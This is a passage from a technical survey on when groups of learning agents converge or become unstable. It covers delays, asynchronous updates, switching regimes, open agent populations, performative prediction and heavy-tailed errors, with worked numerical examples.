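Both methods require a fixed delay that the agents know. *Optimal Learning in Games with Arbitrary Delays* (Esposito, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement for two-player zero-sum games with smooth payoffs. Its method pulls each new action towards several earlier ones, including those whose results have just arrived, and adjusts the strength of these pulls as the delays occur. If both players use it and at most m results are outstanding at any time, their average strategies after T rounds are within a constant times (m + 1)/T of equilibrium. No method can improve on this dependence on m in general. However, the guarantee covers only average play, which can be very close to an equilibrium even when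 the players keep circling it. A designer who needs the actions themselves to settle needs a different result.

Late information about other agents' actions causes similar problems. In *Seeking Nash Equilibrium in Non-cooperative Quadratic Games Under Delayed Information Exchange*, Jiang, Yan and colleagues (2026) let agents estimate one another's actions from old messages and respond to the estimates. As in Itkin's delayed averaging, each agent compares the old messages with its own equally old estimate, and a longer delay requires a lower learning rate. For a delay of one round, they derive one learning rate below which play converges and another above which it diverges. For longer delays, they give a matrix inequality that a designer can check for a chosen rate.

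### Agents that update at different times

Even with current information, agents may update at different times. *First- and Zeroth-Order Learning in Asynchronous Games* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three gradient learners converge at a small learning rate when all update every round, but diverge if the first updates twice as often as the others.

Wang and colleagues prove convergence if each agent's own action affects its payoff gradient more than the actions of all the others combined, after a suitable choice of units. This is the small-gain condition for networks, with gains L_ij/μ_i, where μ_i is the least effect of agent i's own action and L_ij the greatest effect of agent j's. Each agent must also update at least once in every B rounds. For a run of T rounds the learning rate is

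η = B ln(T/B) / (εT),

where ε is the smallest margin by which an agent meets the condition. With B = 5, T = 10,000 and ε = 0.5, the rate is about 0.008. The bound on the final squared distance grows with B³, so doubling the longest gap between updates requires roughly eight times as many rounds for the same guarantee.

The paper also states that strong monotonicity is not enough for agents that update at different times, but its three-agent example doesn't show this because the game is not strongly monotone. If each agent keeps a constant update frequency, strong monotonicity is enough at a sufficiently low learning rate. Dividing each agent's squared distance from equilibrium by its update frequency and adding up the results gives a Lyapunov function. This argument fails when the frequencies keep changing, because the Lyapunov function then changes with them.

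*Asynchronous and time-varying proximal type dynamics multi-agent network games* (2019) proves that agents in a class of network games converge even when they update at different times and use old information, if the longest delay is short enough. For longer delays, smaller steps restore convergence but make it slower.

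## Conditions that change, from outside or through the agents

Late information caused trouble even though the rules of the loop stayed the same. In practice, the rules change too. Some changes come from outside, as when a link fails or a new agent joins. Others come from the agents, whose decisions alter the data they later learn from. The source matters because the two kinds of change can need opposite remedies. Learning faster helps agents follow an outside change, but it can make them overreact to a change they are causing themselves.

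### Two stable regimes that are unstable together

Suppose the deviations of two agents follow one of two matrices. A₁ has rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), so agent 1 adds twice agent 2's deviation to half its own, while agent 2 ignores agent 1. A₂ has rows (0.5, 0) and (2, 0.5), which reverses the roles. Both matrices have a spectral radius of 0.5, so either regime is stable if it lasts. If they alternate every round, however, a deviation of 1 in agent 2 develops as follows:

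(0, 1) → (2, 0.5) → (1, 4.25) → (9, 2.1) → (4.5, 19.1)

The product A₂A₁ has a spectral radius of 4.49, so some deviations grow about 4.5-fold every two rounds. Each regime is a one-way chain that enlarges an error before shrinking it. Under A₁ alone, agent 1's deviation would be 2, 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.6 over the first five rounds. Switching sends the error back to the other agent while it is still large, which creates a feedback loop that neither regime has on its own.

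One remedy is a common Lyapunov function, a single measure of distance from equilibrium that falls in every regime, so no order or speed of switching can make it grow. If the agents in the example added less than 0.75 times the other's deviation instead of twice, the straight-line distance from equilibrium would fall every round in both regimes. Above 0.75, alternating between the regimes makes some deviations grow. The largest error in the warehouse loop is also a common Lyapunov function, so the agents there can change whom they trust every round without losing stability.

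The other remedy is to switch slowly. If each regime in the example lasts at least five rounds, the distance from equilibrium falls by at least 37% from one switch to the next. Four rounds are slightly too few, because a cycle of four rounds in each regime enlarges some deviations by 0.8%.

Nobody can guarantee such a minimum if, say, a link may fail twice in quick succession. In 1999 João Hespanha and Stephen Morse therefore replaced it with an average. The number of switches N in any period of length T must satisfy

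N ≤ N₀ + T/τ,

where τ is the average dwell time and N₀ allows for occasional bursts. As *A general stability criterion for switched linear systems* (2009) explains, some intervals may then be shorter than τ. Suppose each regime has its own Lyapunov function, which falls at rate γ, and changing from one function to another raises the value at most μ-fold. Over the period the value changes by a factor of at most μ^N e^(−γT), so the loop is stable if

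τ > ln μ / γ.

In the example, |x₁| + 20|x₂| falls by at least 40% per round under A₁, and 20|x₁| + |x₂| does the same under A₂. With μ = 20, an average of six rounds per regime is enough for the deviation to die out, though it can first grow considerably during a burst of switches.

*Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2024) gives a counterexample showing that a minimum time between switches can ensure stability when every interval meets it, but not when only the average does. A loop can be stable even if some regimes are unstable, provided the stable ones offset them. If the same measure of distance grows by 10% per round in one regime and halves each round in another, one round of halving offsets seven rounds of growth.

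### Agents that join and leave

In an open multi-agent system, agents join and leave while the others keep running, so the state vector changes length. *Stability of Open Multi-agent Systems over Dynamic Signed Digraphs* (Sekercioglu, Fontan and Dimarogonas, 2026) treats every arrival, departure or changed link as a switch. Agents move towards their allies' values and the opposite of their adversaries' values. Between switches, a Lyapunov function V falls at rate γ. A switch can multiply V by Ω and add a constant Θ, because a newcomer brings its own error.

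The paper's condition is an average dwell time of at least ln Ω / γ, which is about 1.1 time units when Ω = 3 and γ = 1. At exactly that spacing, the bound on V still rises by Θ with every switch, so a system that runs indefinitely needs a longer average dwell time. If switches are evenly spaced at twice the minimum in this example, V just after a switch ends up no higher than 1.5Θ. In a simulation that began with four agents, the errors came very close to zero when the switching times met the condition and deviated noticeably when they did not.

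Some newcomers make the group unstable for as long as they stay. *Consensus Tracking of Perturbed Open Multi-Agent Systems with Repelling Antagonistic Interactions* (Xue, Xiong and Song, 2025) studies agents that should follow a leader but may move away from some neighbours. The group is unstable while repelling links outnumber cooperative ones, however well connected the agents are. It still stays within a bounded distance of the leader if the stable periods last long enough and switches are rare enough on average.

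For example, errors might shrink at rate 1 in stable regimes and grow at rate 0.5 in unstable ones. If the group spends at least half its time in stable regimes, errors shrink at an average rate of at least 0.25. If a switch can triple the error measure, switches must be more than ln 3 / 0.25, or about 4.4, time units apart on average. When disturbances persist, both conditions must hold from every switch onwards, because the average over the whole run could be good despite a long unstable spell near its end.

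Joining and leaving also move the equilibrium. Deplano, Bastianello and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization and Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, bound how far the agents can lag behind it. They divide the distance by the square root of the number of agents, so that a larger group doesn't automatically count as a less accurate one. In the long run this normalised distance is at most

(B + H) / (1 − γ/β).

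Here γ is the factor by which the distance shrinks each round when nothing changes. B is the farthest the solution can move in a round, and H is the farthest from the solution that a newcomer can start, both normalised in the same way. The group's size never falls below β² times its previous value, and β must exceed γ.

When γ = 0.8, B = 1 and H = 2, the bound with fixed membership is B/(1 − γ) = 5. If members change but their number stays constant, the bound is 15. If the group can shrink by up to 19% in a round, it is 27, because the agents with the smallest errors may leave. The bounds of 15 and 27 are pessimistic because the proof allows every agent to be replaced in every round. If only 1% of the agents are replaced per round, the same argument gives 6. But H depends on the worst newcomer, so one agent that arrives with an extreme value can make the guarantee useless.

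Deplano and colleagues simulated a learning problem and found that the distance from the optimum rose in proportion to the rate at which agents joined and left, but stayed bounded. When agents were only replaced, larger groups performed better.

A newcomer whose starting value is harmless can also be poorly informed. *Bandit Learning in General Open Multi-agent Systems* (2026) studies agents that learn by trial which of several options gives the highest reward. The less accurate a newcomer's prior information, the more uncertainty it adds to the group's learning. When membership changes, the best option for the group can change too, so that some of the agents' earlier conclusions no longer apply.

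### Predictions that change what they predict

Agents can shift the equilibrium even when membership and outside conditions stay the same. A forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers elsewhere, and a bank's credit model changes what applicants report about themselves. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt named this performative prediction in 2020. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, write D(θ) for the distribution of the data that appear after someone deploys a model with parameters θ. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on an example z, then θ* is performatively stable when

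θ* minimises, over all θ, the expected loss E[ℓ(z; θ)] for z drawn from D(θ*).

Retraining a performatively stable model on the data it has produced gives the same model back, so the model is an equilibrium of retraining. Retraining does not always lead to such an equilibrium. A performatively stable model is also not necessarily the best one to deploy, because a different model would have produced different data.

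Suppose several navigation apps forecast how many cars will cross a bridge in the next hour. Without forecasts there would be 220, and every car in an app's forecast keeps 0.3 cars away. If each app retrains fully every hour, it adopts the latest count as its next forecast. From the second hour on, all the apps forecast the same number, and

θ(t+1) = θ₀ − L θ(t),

where θ₀ is 220 and L, the collective influence, is the sum of the apps' influences. The stable forecast is θ₀/(1 + L), and retraining multiplies any deviation from it by −L. With three apps, L is 0.9 and deviations die out. With four, L is 1.2 and the stable forecast is 100. A forecast of 110 then leads to 88, 114.4 and 82.7, with each swing 20% larger than the last. Since traffic can't be negative, the forecasts end up alternating between 0 and 220.

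Smaller learning steps restore stability. If each app moves only a fraction η of the way to the latest count, each update multiplies deviations by 1 − η(1 + L). The apps converge when η is below 2/(1 + L).

| Apps | Collective influence L | Effect of full retraining on a deviation | Learning rates η that converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | Multiplies it by −0.9 | Below 1.05 |
| 4 | 1.2 | Multiplies it by −1.2 | Below 0.91 |
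| 10 | 3 | Multiplies it by −3 | Below 0.50 |
| 50 | 15 | Multiplies it by −15 | Below 0.125 |

No app can work out this limit from its own influence alone. At a learning rate of 0.5, nine apps converge, but adding two more prevents convergence even if the original nine change nothing. Old data make the limit stricter. If the 50 apps learn from counts that reflect forecasts from an hour earlier, the rate has to be below 0.067.

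Smaller steps help here because the forecasts are self-defeating. The more traffic the apps predict, the less there is. Other predictions are self-fulfilling, as when forecasts of a price rise make people buy. Each step then multiplies a deviation by 1 + η(L − 1). If L exceeds 1, the deviation grows at every learning rate, and smaller steps only slow the growth.

### From convergence to chaos

Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, prove results of this kind for agents that all predict one outcome from the same features, such as economic data used to predict a price. Each agent gives the features nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The agents' influence on the outcome is linear and self-defeating, with strength λ_i for agent i. To learn, an agent multiplies each weight by exp(−η × gradient), using the gradient of its squared error, and then rescales the weights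 to add up to 1 again.

If the learning rates are small enough and not too unequal, the agents converge to the performatively stable point from any start that gives every feature some weight. Convergence also requires technical conditions, such as the learning rule having no continuous line of resting points. The theorem doesn't give the safe rate as a number. In this model the stable point also minimises the agents' total loss, which isn't true of performative prediction in general.

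The chaos result applies to systems with two features, where all agents share one learning rate. However low that rate is, the system is chaotic once the collective influence L is large enough. In the proof, all agents start with the same weights, so a single number describes the group. The proof uses Li and Yorke's theorem that a one-dimensional system with a cycle of length three has cycles of every length. Such a system also has an uncountable set of starting points from which any two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close but never stay close.

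These two results are compatible because the safe learning rate depends on the group. Each group has one, but any fixed rate will be unsafe for some group with too much influence. Adding agents does not always increase a group's influence. If the agents divide a fixed market among themselves, each newcomer reduces the influence of the others, and L may hardly change.

In Piliouras and Yu's simulated example, the stable weight on one feature is 0.7. Small deviations from it die out only if η(1 + L) is below about 0.48. At a learning rate of 0.05, agents with an influence of 0.3 each can therefore settle if there are 28 of them but not if there are 29. With L = 14 the weight moves irregularly:

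0.20, 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47, 0.96, 0.34, …

Both the irregular movement and the convergence at lower rates persisted when the agents estimated the gradient from small samples. The rescaling keeps the weights between 0 and 1, so the agents can't diverge as the apps' forecasts would without a limit. The chaos result is limited because the chaotic starting points can be so rare that a typical start still leads to a regular cycle, whereas Cheung and Tao's chaos result for games covers almost every starting point.

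### What later work changed

Later papers drop the assumption that all agents predict the same thing and affect it in the same way. In *The Reflexivity Threshold*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) give each agent its own loss and its own influence on every other agent. They collect these influences in a matrix Γ with entries a_ij/μ_i, where a_ij limits how much agent j's model can shift the gradient of agent i's loss, and μ_i is the curvature of that loss. If the spectral radius of Γ is below one, full retraining converges to a unique stable point from any start. This is the small-gain test for networks, applied to retraining. For n apps with an influence of 0.3 each, the spectral radius is 0.3n, so the condition again holds for three apps (0.9) but fails for four (1.2).

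The matrix improves on earlier conditions that summarised the whole network in one number. If 50 agents form a ring and each is influenced only by its predecessor, with strength 0.5, the ring is stable and the spectral radius is 0.5. One earlier measure gives 0.5 × √50, or about 3.5, which is too high to certify that the ring is stable.

Mahrous and Di Pietro also call the value one a phase transition, because just above it they construct systems in which every learner's total loss grows in proportion to time. This evidence is weaker. They prove the growth only for a number of rounds of order 1/ε, where ε is the distance above one, and the noise in their example becomes stronger as ε shrinks. The same calculation works at a distance ε below one, so it shows that noisy feedback makes learning slow on either side of the threshold. It does not show that learning becomes impossible above it.

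Cautious retraining, one remedy that Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest, would not stabilise their own example, in which the influence is self-fulfilling. They also suggest penalising each model for moving away from a fixed reference, which adds to the curvature μ_i and works in both cases. With a penalty of 0.5, the four apps' spectral radius falls from 1.2 to 0.8. The penalty also moves the equilibrium closer to the reference, much as an anchor shifts the opinions of averaging agents.

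Sometimes no stable model exists. Suppose the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is at most one half and 0 otherwise. An agent that retrains on the latest outcome then alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever. Farina and Perdomo cite data showing such a jump in Wisconsin's public schools, where a student's chance of graduating jumps at the score below which schools intervene. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that even when the data respond smoothly, finding a single stable model above the one-agent threshold can be as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium.

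Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by letting agents choose at random among their past models. If a learner has no long-run regret, this random choice is nearly stable, however the data respond. No long-run regret means that the learner's average loss becomes no worse than that of the best single model on the data it has seen. The result extends to several agents. In the example with the jump, an agent that retrains on all past outcomes predicts their average and settles near one half. But the guarantee applies to the past models as a collection, and the model in use may keep changing. With several agents, it applies to their joint history, so they would all have to use models from the same randomly drawn round.

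### Following an equilibrium that moves

When outside conditions keep changing, the best that agents can do is stay close to the current equilibrium. Hadiji, Sachs and Guzmán (2024), in *Tracking solutions of time-varying variational inequalities*, bound the total squared distance for any learner that moves closer to the current equilibrium x*(t) by a factor c < 1 each round:

Σ ‖x(t) − x*(t)‖² ≤ Σ ‖x*(t) − x*(t−1)‖² / (1 − c)² + ‖x(1) − x*(1)‖² / (1 − c).

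In the hiding game at a learning rate of 0.2, c is about 0.89. If the equilibrium moves by 0.1 per round, the agents' long-run root-mean-square distance from it is at most about 0.95. Because the bound squares each movement, one jump of 100 counts as much as 10,000 movements of 1.

A faster learner has a smaller c and tracks changes more closely, but it also responds more to noise. Suppose an agent tracks a quantity that rises by 0.01 per round, using readings whose noise has a standard deviation of 1. At a learning rate of 0.5, it lags by 0.02, but noise adds a typical error of 0.58. At a rate of 0.01, noise adds 0.07, but the lag is 1. The best rate is about 0.07, which gives a total error of about 0.24.

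A learning rate that falls to zero suits conditions that fluctuate around a fixed pattern. *Learning in Time-Varying Monotone Network Games with Dynamic Populations* (2024) shows that agents with such a rate converge to the equilibrium of the average game, even though the set of players keeps changing.

When conditions alternate regularly, an agent can converge at low and high learning rates but diverge at rates between them. Suppose an agent minimises two quadratic functions in turn, with curvatures 1 and 10 and the same minimum. Two rounds of gradient descent at learning rate η multiply its error by (1 − η)(1 − 10η). The agent converges if η is below 0.23, diverges between 0.23 and 0.87 and converges again between 0.87 and 1.1. For functions that are not quadratic, Hadiji and colleagues also find cycles and chaos at intermediate rates. Convergence at a high learning rate is therefore little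 evidence that a lower one is safe. For conditions that repeat, the same researchers propose combining several learners, each designed for a different possible period. This keeps the total error low when the agent knows only the longest period that might occur.

Before raising or lowering the learning rate, a designer needs to know whether the agents cause the drift. Freezing every model for a while would help show this, because data that keep drifting while the models stay fixed must have another cause. Competing firms are unlikely to agree to such a test. Records of normal operation are harder to interpret. Mahrous and Di Pietro point out that one outside shock can change both one agent's model and another agent's data, which looks like influence between the two.

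## How large and how frequent errors may be

Unlike a rule change, which can last, an error is usually temporary, and the loop may recover before the next one occurs. All the loops in this section pull the state back from any distance, so they can recover from a single error of any size. Their stability depends on how often errors occur and whether an error adds to the deviation or multiplies it.

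### One large error

If a loop multiplies its deviation by 0.8 every round, an error of size E falls below 1 after ln E / (−ln 0.8) rounds. This is 31 rounds for an error of 1,000 and 62 for an error of a million, so making the error ten times larger adds only about ten rounds. The multiplier matters more. Raising it to 0.98 increases the recovery time for an error of 1,000 from 31 rounds to 342.

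These figures assume that corrections grow in proportion to the error. If agents can correct towards the truth by at most 5 units per round, recovery slows to about 210 rounds for an error of 1,000 and almost 200,000 rounds for an error of a million. Capping how strongly agents react to one another is still useful because it keeps deviations bounded.

The input-to-state bound, five times the largest error for a multiplier of 0.8, says little when errors have no practical maximum. Suppose errors are equally likely to be positive or negative and their size follows a power law with tail index 1.5 that starts at 1. The largest of a million such errors is typically around 10,000, which puts the bound at 50,000, and a longer run raises it further. A more useful bound gives less weight to older errors:

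|x(t)| ≤ 0.8^t |x(0)| + |w(t−1)| + 0.8 |w(t−2)| + 0.64 |w(t−3)| + …

An error from j rounds earlier can keep the deviation above a high level x only if it was larger than x/0.8^j. Summing the power-law probabilities of such errors over all j shows that a deviation above x is about 3.5 times as likely as a single error above x. The deviation therefore exceeds 100 in about 0.35% of rounds.

The tail index of the deviation is still 1.5. *The Intrinsic Instability of Financial Markets* (2015) gives the general theorem, which goes back to Grincevičius and Grey. If additive errors have a power-law tail, the state has the same tail index, even when the multiplier varies at random, provided that the multipliers do not create a heavier tail themselves.

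### Errors that multiply the deviation

An agent that applies a correction in the wrong units might multiply the existing deviation by 20. Let V be a Lyapunov function that falls at rate c between errors, and let each error multiply it by at most m. The argument for the average dwell time of switching regimes then applies to errors too, with m now measuring a real jump in the deviation. The loop recovers if the average gap between errors stays above

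ln m / c.

If V falls by 10% per round, c is 0.105, and for m = 20 the average gap between errors must exceed 28.4 rounds. With evenly spaced errors, V shrinks by 6% from one error to the next at a gap of 29 rounds and grows by 5% at a gap of 28. The required gap grows with the logarithm of m, so errors that multiply V by 400 need only twice the gap.

Hespanha, Liberzon and Teel (2008) prove in *Lyapunov Conditions for the Input-to-State Stability of Impulsive Systems* that the loop then tolerates bounded disturbances as well as these errors. As with switches, the condition allows bursts of up to N₀ extra errors, where N₀ is fixed. The loop still recovers if N₀ is large, but it can make large excursions first. Three errors in quick succession multiply V by 8,000, and the loop needs 85 rounds to undo the increase.

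A designer should leave a margin above the minimum gap. In the long run, V takes about 340 rounds to halve when the gap is 29 rounds, but about 13 when the gap is 60.

The same theorem covers loops that drift on their own and need occasional corrections. If V grows by 5% per round and each correction halves it, the corrections must come less than 14.2 rounds apart on average.

Dashkovskiy and Mironchenko (2012), in *Dwell-Time Conditions for Robust Stability of Impulsive Systems*, relax the condition slightly, so that recovery may be slower than exponential, and argue that it cannot be relaxed further. Their example is a system with one variable that falls at exactly rate c and jumps by exactly the factor m at each error. This system is not asymptotically stable if the error times violate the relaxed condition. Someone who knows only c and m therefore cannot safely allow more errors than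 the relaxed condition permits. A particular group of agents may still tolerate more, because c describes its slowest recovery and m its worst error.

When errors differ in size, treating them all as the worst one makes the stability condition much stricter than necessary. Dashkovskiy and Feketa (2016), in *Input-to-state Stability of Impulsive Systems with Different Jump Maps*, give the example of a store whose stock shrinks continuously at a rate of 0.2 per day. A delivery doubles the stock on odd days, and a truck removes 40% of it on even days. If every jump were a doubling, the jumps would have to be at least 3.5 days apart to keep the stock from growing. With the actual jumps, the logarithm of the stock changes by ln 2 + ln 0.6 − 0.4 = −0.22 over two days, so the stock falls by about 20% every two days. Dashkovskiy and Feketa prove that a condition on this sum is enough for input-to-state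 stability.

The result extends to two connected systems that suffer errors at different times, provided the small-gain condition holds. V is again the larger of the two weighted deviations. In this theorem, errors in either system count, but a correction that reaches only one system does not, because the other may have the larger deviation. By the same reasoning, if each of ten agents can multiply the group's V by 20, each must err less than once in 284 rounds on average. This figure is cautious because simultaneous errors by two agents raise the larger deviation 20-fold, not 400-fold.

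The speed of recovery can also depend on the size of the deviation. The minimum gap between errors is then the longest time the system needs to return to the deviation it had before an error. In another example by Dashkovskiy and Mironchenko, a deviation x shrinks at the rate x³, and an error raises it to x + x³. Without other disturbances, a deviation of 10 jumps to 1,010 but is back at 10 after 0.005 time units. Very small deviations take the longest, almost one time unit, so any gap longer than one time unit is enough. If agents' corrections are capped, large deviations take the longest. With a cap of 5 units per round, undoing an error that doubles the deviation takes 20 rounds if the deviation was 100 and 2,000 rounds if it was 10,000, so no fixed gap is safe for deviations of every size.

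### Random errors and Kesten's theorem

If errors arrive at random, clusters of every length eventually occur, and no fixed N₀ covers them all. Suppose a deviation follows

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B,

where B is ordinary noise, for example normal with mean zero. The multiplier A is 0.5 with probability 0.9 and 3 with probability 0.1, drawn afresh each round. On average one round in ten triples the deviation, and the nine halvings outweigh the tripling by a factor of 170. But in any given round there is a chance of one in 100,000 that five triplings in a row begin, which together multiply the deviation by 243.

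The average logarithm of A is 0.9 ln 0.5 + 0.1 ln 3 = −0.51. Because this is negative, the state settles into a fixed distribution from any starting point, provided the logarithm of large values of the noise |B| has a finite mean (Rhee, Ryu and Seo, 2025, *Exit Time Analysis For Kesten's Stochastic Recurrence Equations*). Every power law meets this condition.

The variance of this fixed distribution is infinite. The average of A² is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.125, so the mean squared deviation grows without limit, by 12.5% plus the variance of B each round. The mean square also grew for the earlier quadrupling agent, but without fresh noise the deviation shrank toward zero in practically every run. Here, noise keeps adding small deviations, which the next cluster of triplings enlarges.

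Harry Kesten proved in 1973 what the tail of such a distribution looks like. The tail index κ is the positive solution of

E[A^κ] = 1,

where E denotes the average and A stands for the multiplier's absolute value. A short calculation makes this plausible. Suppose the chance of a deviation above a large x is C x^(−κ). At that size B hardly matters, so the chance one round later is the chance that A times the old deviation exceeds x. This is the average of C (x/A)^(−κ), or C x^(−κ) E[A^κ]. In a fixed distribution both chances must be equal, so E[A^κ] must be one.

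For the example, the equation is 0.9 × 0.5^κ + 0.1 × 3^κ = 1. The left side is 1 at κ = 0, falls to 0.75 at κ = 1 and returns to 1 at κ ≈ 1.83, which is the tail index. Deviations ten times as large are therefore only about 68 times as rare. Rhee and colleagues prove that the average time until the deviation first exceeds a level R grows roughly like R^κ. If the average logarithm were positive, this time would grow only like ln R.

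The feedback loop can turn ordinary errors into extreme states, so a rare, enormous deviation in the records does not necessarily come from an equally large error.

Making the noise B ten times smaller makes every deviation ten times smaller, but the tail remains, with κ still at 1.83. *Boolean Cumulants and Exact Reduced Descriptions of Renewal-Driven Systems* (2026) confirms numerically, for a class of randomly switching systems, that the multipliers alone determine the tail index. With bounded noise, the tail disappears if no multiplier exceeds one. *Heavy tail properties of stationary solutions of multidimensional stochastic recursions* illustrates this with a state that is multiplied by a random multiplier and then increased by 1 every round. If the multiplier is 1/2 or 1/3 with equal probability, the state ends up between 1.5 and 2. If it is 1/3 or 2, the state has a power-law tail,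 with an index of only about 0.52.

The acceptable frequency of multiplying errors depends on which guarantee a designer wants. The table assumes that the deviation halves in every error-free round and that the added noise is ordinary.

| An error multiplies the deviation by | Fixed distribution if the chance per round is | Finite mean deviation if it is | Finite variance if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
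| 3 | below 39% | below 20% | below 8.6% |
| 10 | below 23% | below 5.3% | below 0.75% |
| 100 | below 13% | below 0.50% | below 0.0075% |

For large m, the permitted frequency falls like 1/ln m in the second column, 1/m in the third and 1/m² in the last. Whether an error is tenfold or hundredfold therefore matters little if the loop only has to settle down, but a finite variance requires the hundredfold error to be 100 times rarer than the tenfold one. Size and frequency can also offset each other. A tenfold error in 1% of rounds gives a tail index of 1.86, almost the same as a threefold error in 10% of rounds.

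Some guarantees remain when the variance is infinite. In the example with triplings, the average of A is 0.75, so the average absolute deviation is at most four times the average size of the noise. The deviation therefore exceeds 100 times the average size of the noise at most 4% of the time. The median and other percentiles also remain meaningful, since they exist for every distribution.

For a group of agents, A is a matrix, and Kesten's equation involves the average growth of long products of such matrices, which is hard to compute. Rhee and colleagues explain that this growth is at most the average of ‖A‖^s, where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a deviation. If the average of ‖A‖² is below one, the variance is finite. Like a product of layer norms, this test is conservative, so the variance may be finite even when the average is one or more.

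### Learning that creates its own extremes

Learning agents can generate random multipliers even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose an agent fits one weight by least squares, using a fresh example in each step. Each step multiplies the weight's error by 1 − ηa², where η is the learning rate and a is the example's input, drawn from a standard normal distribution. At η = 0.7 the multiplier averages 0.3, so the mean error shrinks, but about one example in eleven has an input so large that the step overshoots and enlarges the error. The average squared multiplier is (1 − η)² + 2η² = 1.07, so the variance of the weight is infinite. If the agent averages two examples in each step, the average squared multiplier drops to 0.58 and the variance is finite.

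*Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in Decentralized SGD* (Gürbüzbalaban, Hu and colleagues, 2022) studies groups of such learners. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), an agent estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. In the decentralised version, each agent averages its parameters with its neighbours' and then takes a gradient step on its own data. For least squares, the joint parameters follow Kesten's equation with the random matrix W − ηH, where W holds the averaging weights, η is the learning rate and H is the curvature computed from the current examples. The parameters can then have infinite variance even when the data are normally distributed. As long as the estimated tail index is at least one, it rises with the number of examples per step and falls with the learning rate.

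Links between agents can make extremes rarer or more common. Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues compared linked agents with agents that learn separately from equal shares of the data. For normally distributed inputs, links make the tail lighter if the learning rate or the network is small enough, and heavier if either is large enough. Their experiments with neural networks, including the image classifier ResNet-20, also showed heavy-tailed behaviour. Designers who add links to stabilise a group should therefore recheck the learning rate.

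### Learning from heavy-tailed feedback

*Heavy-Tailed and Long-Range Dependent Noise in Stochastic Approximation* (Chandak, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) proves that gradient learners in strongly monotone games still converge when the noise in their feedback is heavy-tailed with infinite variance. The noise must be independent from round to round, with mean zero and a finite average of |noise|^p for some p between 1 and 2. For power-law noise, this average is finite for any p below the tail index. If the learning rate is proportional to 1/k, where k is the round, the average of ‖x(k) − x*‖^p falls at least as fast as k^(−(p−1)), without clipping extreme values.

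The usual proof tracks the mean squared distance, which is already infinite after one round. Chandak and colleagues instead separate a running average of the noise, in which each extreme value carries less and less weight. Their result implies that the mean distance falls at least as fast as k^(−(p−1)/p). At this guaranteed rate, halving the distance takes four times as many rounds for noise of finite variance, eight times as many for p = 1.5, and 64 times as many for p = 1.2.

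In one simulation, twelve wireless links chose their transmission power on four channels. Convergence slowed as the tail of the noise became heavier, and at a tail index of 1 the links did not appear to converge. This is plausible because the average of many readings with that noise is spread as widely as a single reading. However, power limits kept every action bounded, so no error could move the links' power levels very far. In a separate simulation of a single learner, extreme errors showed up as spikes, and the average over 1,000 runs tended to lie closer to the 90th percentile than to the median, so it makes a typical run look worse than it was.

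Errors that persist across rounds slow learning even if none is extreme. If the correlation between errors h rounds apart falls only as h^(−δ), where 0 < δ < 1, Chandak and colleagues guarantee a mean squared distance after k rounds that falls as k^(−δ), compared with 1/k for independent errors.

Designers can't tell from the mean error how bad the worst one run in a million will be. *Concentration of General Stochastic Approximation Under Heavy-Tailed Markovian Noise* (Agrawal, Maguluri and Zubeldia, 2026) derives bounds that hold in all rounds at once with any chosen confidence. It first assumes that the added noise is bounded and that the learning rate is proportional to 1/k, where k is the round number. If only the added noise can enlarge the error, the bound on the squared error grows in proportion to ln(1/q), where q is the accepted chance of failure. If some updates can enlarge the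 error even without that noise, the bound grows like a higher power of ln(1/q), which depends on the learning rate and on how much those updates can enlarge the error. Lowering q from 1% to one in a million triples the bound in the first case and, if the power is 5, multiplies it by 243 in the second.

The learning-rate schedule also affects how often extreme errors occur. When some updates can enlarge the error, a constant rate leads to power-law tails, as in Kesten's theorem, while a rate that falls like 1/k makes extremes much rarer. A standard way to minimise the variance is to use rates that fall more slowly than 1/k and average over all past states. Agrawal and colleagues warn that this method produces much heavier tails than a rate of 1/k, so it may be a poor choice where one large deviation does lasting harm.

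Their results for power-law noise are weaker. If no update can enlarge the error, the bound shrinks over time only when the noise's tail index is above 4. In the case with a power of 5, the index must exceed 12. These thresholds probably reflect the method of proof more than the learners' behaviour, since Chandak and colleagues prove convergence for much heavier tails when the noise is purely additive. Neither paper covers infinite-variance noise together with updates that sometimes enlarge the error, which real groups of learning agents could well face.

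Strong monotonicity is also a demanding assumption. *Decentralized Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2025) cites findings that plain gradient methods can slow down or collapse in training without it. Common remedies are clipping, which shortens any gradient that exceeds a maximum length, and normalisation, which gives all gradients the same length. Both are harder to use in a group without a central server. Suppose three agents must agree on one number, and their own data favour 1, 1 and −2. The best compromise under squared error is 0, where their gradients of −1, −1 and 2 cancel. If each agent clips its gradient at 1, the gradients at 0 become −1, −1 and 1, and the group moves to 0.5, a permanent error that clipping causes even without noise. *Decentralized SGD under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) examines whether the standard decentralised method with clipping can still learn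 at the best possible rate.

*Median-of-Means for Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Heavy-Tailed Games* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that needs no clipping threshold. In each round, every player takes several readings of its gradient, divides them into blocks, averages each block and uses the median of the block averages. If eight readings are 100 and one is 1,000, the plain average is 200. Dividing them into three blocks of three gives averages of 100, 100 and 400, with a median of 100.

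In strongly monotone games with bounded actions, practically every run of this method converges to the equilibrium, even if the noise has infinite variance, but the number of readings per round must keep growing. If the average of |noise|^1.5 is finite, each player needs about k^1.5 readings in round k, or 1,000 in round 100, for the squared distance to the equilibrium to fall roughly like 1/k. Per reading, this guaranteed rate is slower than the one for plain gradient play, but it applies to single runs and not just to their average.

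The median also differs from the mean when large errors fall mostly on one side. Sun and colleagues therefore combine it with the mean, whose weight shrinks over time. For the same noise, their proof of this version requires the number of readings to grow faster than k², where k is the round number. That means around 10,000 readings per player in round 100.

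## Extreme errors that move the system to another regime

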